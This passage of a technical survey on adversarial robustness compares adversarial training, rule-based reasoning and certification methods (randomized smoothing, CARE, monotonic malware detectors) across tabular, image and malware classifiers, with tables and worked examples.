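To explain the difference, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction and size of the changes each attack made. They measured size as the distance from the original to the attacked input, divided by the distance from the original to the nearest real example of the attacker's target class. On network traffic, the unrealistic attacks and the realistic ones moved inputs in similar directions and about equally far. On malware, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in different directions and a much shorter distance, so the model trained on inputs unlike those that realistic attacks produce.

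Realistic attacks take longer to run than PGD, and the gap is largest where realistic attacks are most needed. On network traffic, a realistic attack took about eight times as long as PGD. On malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and the realistic attack took 45 seconds. At those speeds, generating 10,000 training examples would take 20 seconds with PGD and more than five days with the realistic attack.

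### Adding synthetic records

Synthetic records that obey the domain rules could bring domain knowledge into training. Simonetto and colleagues supply synthetic data made with and without rule enforcement, but their results don't separate the two. The results do allow four-cell comparisons with synthetic data in place of rules. The table shows the percentage of bad loans rejected under CAA for three widely differing cases from the credit data.

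| Network and generator | Neither | Synthetic data | Adversarial training | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME with TVAE | 2.4 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 66.1 | +57.4 |
| TabTransformer with TVAE | 7.9 | 4.8 | 70.3 | 66.5 | −0.7 |
| RLN with GOGGLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 | 32.0 | −31.0 |

TVAE is a neural network that learns to produce records like the real ones. Its records alone did not make VIME more robust, but they were very effective when combined with adversarial training. That combination lowered clean accuracy by less than two points compared with the ordinary network. However, TVAE slightly reduced TabTransformer's robustness.

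Of these generators, GOGGLE comes closest to a source of domain rules because it explicitly learns which fields depend on one another. It halved RLN's robust accuracy, although it raised VIME's from 10.4% to 53.2%. Cutmix was the augmentation that did best most often across the benchmark, in 7 of 20 cases. It takes half the fields from one record and half from another of the same class, so it can easily combine one loan's amount with another's instalment. These results give little reason to think that synthetic data is useful because it obeys the rules, but only a direct comparison of valid and invalid synthetic records could settle the question.

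### Models that learn from a table of examples

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested a newer type of model that is trained in advance on many artificial tables. To classify a new record, it reads a set of labelled examples, called the context, and needs no further training. Under CAA, two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, rejected only 9.0% and 10.2% of bad loans, while the ordinary STG rejected 52.6% in the same tests.

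This design allows adversarial training without changing the weights. Djilani and colleagues attacked part of the context, put the attacked records back with their correct labels, and repeated this for the other parts. The table compares that method with ordinary adversarial training of TabPFNv2's weights. The attacks followed the rules in both training and testing. Each score is the percentage of the targeted class that was classified correctly.

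| Training | Credit, CAPGD | Credit, CAA | Phishing, CAPGD | Phishing, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 9.0 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Weights, trained on CAA | 20.6 | 12.0 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Context, trained on CAPGD | 42.0 | 14.7 | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| Context, trained on CAA | 49.3 | 41.2 | 96.1 | 69.4 |

Changing the context worked much better than changing the weights, and clean scores stayed about the same. On the credit data, changing the context still scored below the best specialised network, an adversarially trained TabTransformer (69.9% under CAA), but did not fall as low as STG (13.4%) or TabNet (0%).

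Training on attacks that obey the domain rules was not enough by itself. The context trained on CAPGD caught 94.7% of phishing addresses when the test used CAPGD, but only 25.9% when the test added the genetic search, almost the same as with no defence.

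## Can proofs replace attacks in the comparison?

An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, because a better attack may find more errors. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer. A model with 60% certified accuracy will therefore keep at least 60% accuracy on those test inputs under any attack within that budget, including adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet.

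### Randomized smoothing

Most of the guarantees below rely on randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight bound. It works with any classifier that copes well with random noise:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the image.
2. Classify the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times, often 10,000 or 100,000, and answer with the most common label.
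4. Use the counts to estimate p_A, the probability of the winning label, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up.

The answer then stays the same for every change with an L2 length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The proof works because the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly changed version have nearly the same distribution, so a small change can shift only a limited share of the votes.

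The probabilities come from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1% per image. Sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, we can only conclude that p_A is above about 99.93%, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about a third of one level out of 255. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows changes with an L2 length of up to about 6, which is 12 times as large.

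SmoothAdv combines smoothing with adversarial training by training the underlying network on images that are both noisy and attacked. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits it with state-of-the-art L2 radii. SmoothAdv is the natural baseline for a smoothed system with rules.

### Passing a guarantee through a reasoning step

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning*, certified a system of detectors and rules in two stages. They first bound how far an attack can move each detector. If p is a detector's average output over the noisy copies, an attack with an L2 budget of C can only move it within

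$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-C/\sigma\big)\;\le\;p'\;\le\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+C/\sigma\big)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 and C is 0.25. A sign classifier gives "stop sign" 0.60, and a shape detector gives "octagon" 0.95. An attack could lower these to 0.40 and 0.87. The sign classifier alone has no guarantee, since 0.40 is below one half.

The second stage finds the worst conclusion that these ranges allow. If the only consistent combinations are an octagonal stop sign and a circular speed limit, as in the earlier example, the worst case occurs when both outputs are at their lowest. The weights are then 0.40 × 0.87 = 0.35 for the stop sign and 0.60 × 0.13 = 0.08 for the speed limit. "Stop sign" keeps a probability of at least 0.82, so the system has a guarantee that its sign classifier alone does not.

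This method can underestimate robustness because it assumes that one change could do the most harm to both detectors at once, which may be impossible. Finding the worst case is also much harder with many connected rules. Yang and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard as the reasoning itself, which can take exponential time. Their algorithm instead computes a limit that is always valid but may be loose.

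They tested the method on the same 12 German road signs as KEMLP, with 25 networks in total. The table gives the best certified accuracy in percent at each L2 radius.

| Radius | Smoothing alone | Smoothing with rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8 | 96.0 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 0.8 |

The gain shrinks as the radius grows, and the baseline had no adversarial training. Yang and colleagues also tested rules on financial news, such as requiring a stock's reported change to match its prices on two consecutive days. Certified accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.8% at the largest attack budget. But they had no good way to certify text classifiers, so they assumed how far an attack could move each output. The experiment therefore tests the reasoning step but not the networks that read the text.

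### A certified four-cell comparison

*CARE* avoids the two stages by smoothing the whole system at once. Every noisy copy passes through all the detectors and the reasoning step, and its final answer counts as one vote. One version also trains the main network with SmoothAdv, which fills all four cells of the comparison. The detectors had only ordinary training on noisy images.

AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with rules such as "a raccoon is furry". Word50 contains pictures of 50 five-letter words, with rules that connect each word to its letters. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at one noise level per dataset. Accuracy at radius 0 is clean accuracy.

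| Dataset | Radius | Neither | Rules | Adversarial training | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 0 | 59.6 | 87.0 | 57.2 | 85.0 | +0.4 |
| AwA2 | 2.0 | 22.8 | 61.0 | 34.0 | 59.2 | −13.0 |
| Word50 | 0 | 42.0 | 96.0 | 55.6 | 91.6 | −18.0 |
| Word50 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 68.8 | 24.8 | 63.0 | −22.6 |
| Road signs | 0 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 87.9 | +6.7 |
| Road signs | 1.0 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 56.8 | 57.2 | −1.6 |

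On road signs, the result resembles KEMLP's. Adversarial training does slightly better than rules under attack, and adding rules to it restores most of the lost clean accuracy. But the test set has only 486 images, so the 1.5-point lead is about seven images, and the gain from adding rules at a radius of 1.0 is two images.

Rules did far better than adversarial training on the other two datasets, Word50 and AwA2, where using both was slightly worse than using rules alone. Word50 suits rules unusually well because any three correct letters are enough to identify the word. The AwA2 result is more surprising, but SmoothAdv may have been at a disadvantage there. It was trained with a single budget for that dataset, apparently an L2 distance of 1.0, and the table reports its results at 2.0.

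Extra networks alone do not explain the gain on AwA2. At a medium noise level, enlarging a group of networks without rules from 3 to 30 members raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 46.4% to 48.2%. With a SmoothAdv main network, replacing the reasoning step with a linear classifier that received the same outputs gave 36.0% at a radius of 2.0, compared with 34.0% for the main network alone and 59.2% with rules.

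The linear classifier was probably badly trained, which weakens the apparent evidence that the rules account for nearly all of the gain. Its clean accuracy was 52.8%, even though it received the answers of the main network, which scored 57.2%. (Without SmoothAdv, the paper's figures for this control are identical to those of another baseline at every radius, so one set may be a copying error.) AwA2 also lists attributes for each species, not for each photograph, so a "furry" detector learns to separate one group of species from another. Random groups might work as well, but nobody seems to have tested this here either.

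The rules contributed much less on PDF malware. The paper's highlighted result is a rise in certified accuracy from 22.6% to 54.5% when an attacker can change seven of a file's 3,514 yes-or-no features. But a single network trained on the same extra labels, without the rules, reached 53.8%, a difference of about four of the 615 test files.

### The cost of the detectors

The AwA2 gain also required many detectors. The next table gives results for an ordinary main network with the same noise level as before, at a radius of 2.0.

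| Detectors used | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| 10 | 29.2% |
| 30 | 40.8% |
| 50 | 49.0% |
| 70 | 57.8% |
| All | 61.0% |

The paper says that ten detectors are enough to beat the baselines, but SmoothAdv scored 34.0% here with no detectors. The full system has 85 attribute detectors and others for groups such as big cats. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies takes at least 860,000 network evaluations. Yang and colleagues report 5.39 seconds per road sign for their 25 networks, which is acceptable in a study but slow for a car.

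### Comparing a proof with an attack

Comparing one model's certified accuracy with another's accuracy under attack is usually unfair, because the first is a lower limit on robust accuracy and the second an upper limit. On AwA2 with σ = 0.5, no photograph can get a certified radius above about 1.6, so *CARE* and SmoothAdv both have 0% certified accuracy at a budget of 2.4. Under an actual attack of that size, *CARE* kept 55.6% accuracy and SmoothAdv 38.6%. Comparing *CARE*'s certified 0% with SmoothAdv's 38.6% under attack would wrongly favor adversarial training.

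A proven score can be validly compared with a score under attack only when the proven score is higher. With σ = 1.0, *CARE* with an ordinary main network has 52.8% certified accuracy at 2.4. The best SmoothAdv network kept at most 38.6% under attack, so the system with rules is at least 14 points more accurate on these photographs, and no stronger attack could reverse that. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for rules over adversarial training, though the system with rules had many more networks and labels.

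Reporting both scores for each model also shows how uncertain its true robust accuracy is. On Word50 at a budget of 0.8, *CARE* with an ordinary main network had 37.8% certified accuracy and 69.6% accuracy under an attack on the word and letter networks together, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between. For SmoothAdv, the range was only 8.4% to 10.2%.

Comparing the two scores can also reveal mistakes. On road signs at a budget of 0.6, the paper lists 66.3% certified accuracy for one SmoothAdv network but 65.6% accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so it can't exceed the upper limit set by attacks on the same images. The two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in how they counted images on which the vote was too close to decide. The 0.7-point gap is small compared with the 14-point lead on AwA2.

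### Does the reasoning step itself add weakness?

A designer might worry that a reasoning step gives the attacker one more thing to exploit. Chen and Zhao studied this for their attribute-based system, a neural probabilistic circuit, whose reasoning step is a probability model. They measure the harm from an attack by how far it moves the predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attributes are independent once the image is fixed, the movement in the class probabilities is at most the sum of the movements in the attributes:

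$$\Delta_{\text{class}} \le \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_K$$

Suppose a road sign has four attributes and no attack within the budget can move any of them by more than 0.05. The class probabilities then move by at most the sum, 0.20. A stop sign that starts at 0.75 keeps at least 0.55, so the prediction does not change. If each attribute could move by 0.3, the bound would be 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can never change by more than 1.

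The probability model does not appear in this limit, so Chen and Zhao conclude that adding it does not reduce robustness, which is a weaker claim than saying it improves robustness. The inequality holds even for uninformative attributes, whereas the gain in the stop-sign example came from a particular rule and a reliable octagon detector.

They also prove a limit on the harm to their improved version, which tolerates a few wrong attributes. Under a condition on how much the recogniser's outputs can change, the limit for the ordinary version is 50,000 times as large for five attributes with ten values each. But the harm can never exceed 1, and a loose limit doesn't show that a model is weak.

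The experiments measure accuracy under attack but do not certify it. In one experiment, each image shows five handwritten digits and the class is their sum. Chen and Zhao kept only combinations of digits that made any two classes differ in all five places, so this improved version could tolerate two errors. When an attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.11 (28/255) targeted one digit, accuracy fell below 40% for the ordinary version but stayed above 80% for the improved one.

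The two versions did about equally well on road signs, where attacking one attribute also changed the others. Every diamond in that dataset is white, for example, so the network may have used shape to judge colour. Adversarial training of the attribute network reduced this effect and made both versions more robust. This is a good reason to combine rules with adversarial training, because a rule can correct one wrong attribute only if the rest stay right. The rival models do not seem to have had adversarial training, so their lower scores are weak evidence that the rules help.

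### Malware detectors that added content cannot fool

Domain knowledge can also give a proof without noise or sampling. Someone hiding malware can easily add harmless content to a file, but removing the harmful parts may stop the malware from working. A monotonic classifier uses this difference because adding a feature never lowers its suspicion score.

Suppose a detector flags any file that scores 4 or more. Encrypting the user's files adds 3 points and starting automatically adds 2, so malware that does both scores 5. An ordinary classifier may also subtract 2 points for a normal-looking metadata section, because it has learned that files with one are usually safe. If the attacker adds such a section, the score drops to 3 and the malware gets through. A monotonic classifier can't give the section a negative weight, so the score stays at 5 or more however much the attacker adds. This guarantee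 has no ε, and it covers every file the detector flags, not just those in a test set.

Íncer Romeo and colleagues proposed monotonic classification for malware in 2018, and *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) treats such global guarantees more generally. The guarantee requires the features to be monotonic as well as the classifier. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that histograms usually are not, since adding one kind of content lowers the share of every other kind. It also proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one with suitably transformed features. A monotonic detector therefore need not be less accurate than other detectors that resist the same attacker, but the designer still has to find the right features.

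With existing features, requiring a classifier to be monotonic lowers accuracy and increases false alarms. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), an ordinary neural network had 99.9% accuracy and wrongly flagged 7 of every 10,000 safe files (0.07%). Monotonic classifiers built from decision trees averaged about 99% accuracy and wrongly flagged up to 200 of every 10,000 (2%). The same paper notes that the 2018 detector caught only 62% of malware in a much larger test that respected the order in which files appeared.

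The monotonic classifiers lost 0.9 points of accuracy, while adversarial training lost 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues. But the error rate rose about tenfold for the monotonic classifiers, from 0.1% to 1%, and less than threefold for adversarial training, from 4.8% to 12.7%. The tasks are too different to determine from either measure which method sacrifices more accuracy. That would require testing a monotonic and an adversarially trained detector on the same files, at the same false-alarm rate. *More Is Never Less* (2026) aims for robustness to added content without too much loss of accuracy, which suggests that the loss is still a concern.

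Each proof also covers only a specified set of changes. A monotonic detector resists any amount of added content, but it has no guarantee if the attacker can remove a suspicious feature by rewriting the malware. *CARE*'s guarantee for PDF files covers both additions and removals, but certified accuracy falls to 13.5% once the attacker can change eight features. Gaussian smoothing covers small L2 changes to a photograph and gives no useful guarantee against a sticker or a rotation, which can change many pixels by a large amount. For those attacks, a researcher needs either a different proof or a test with the strongest attack available.
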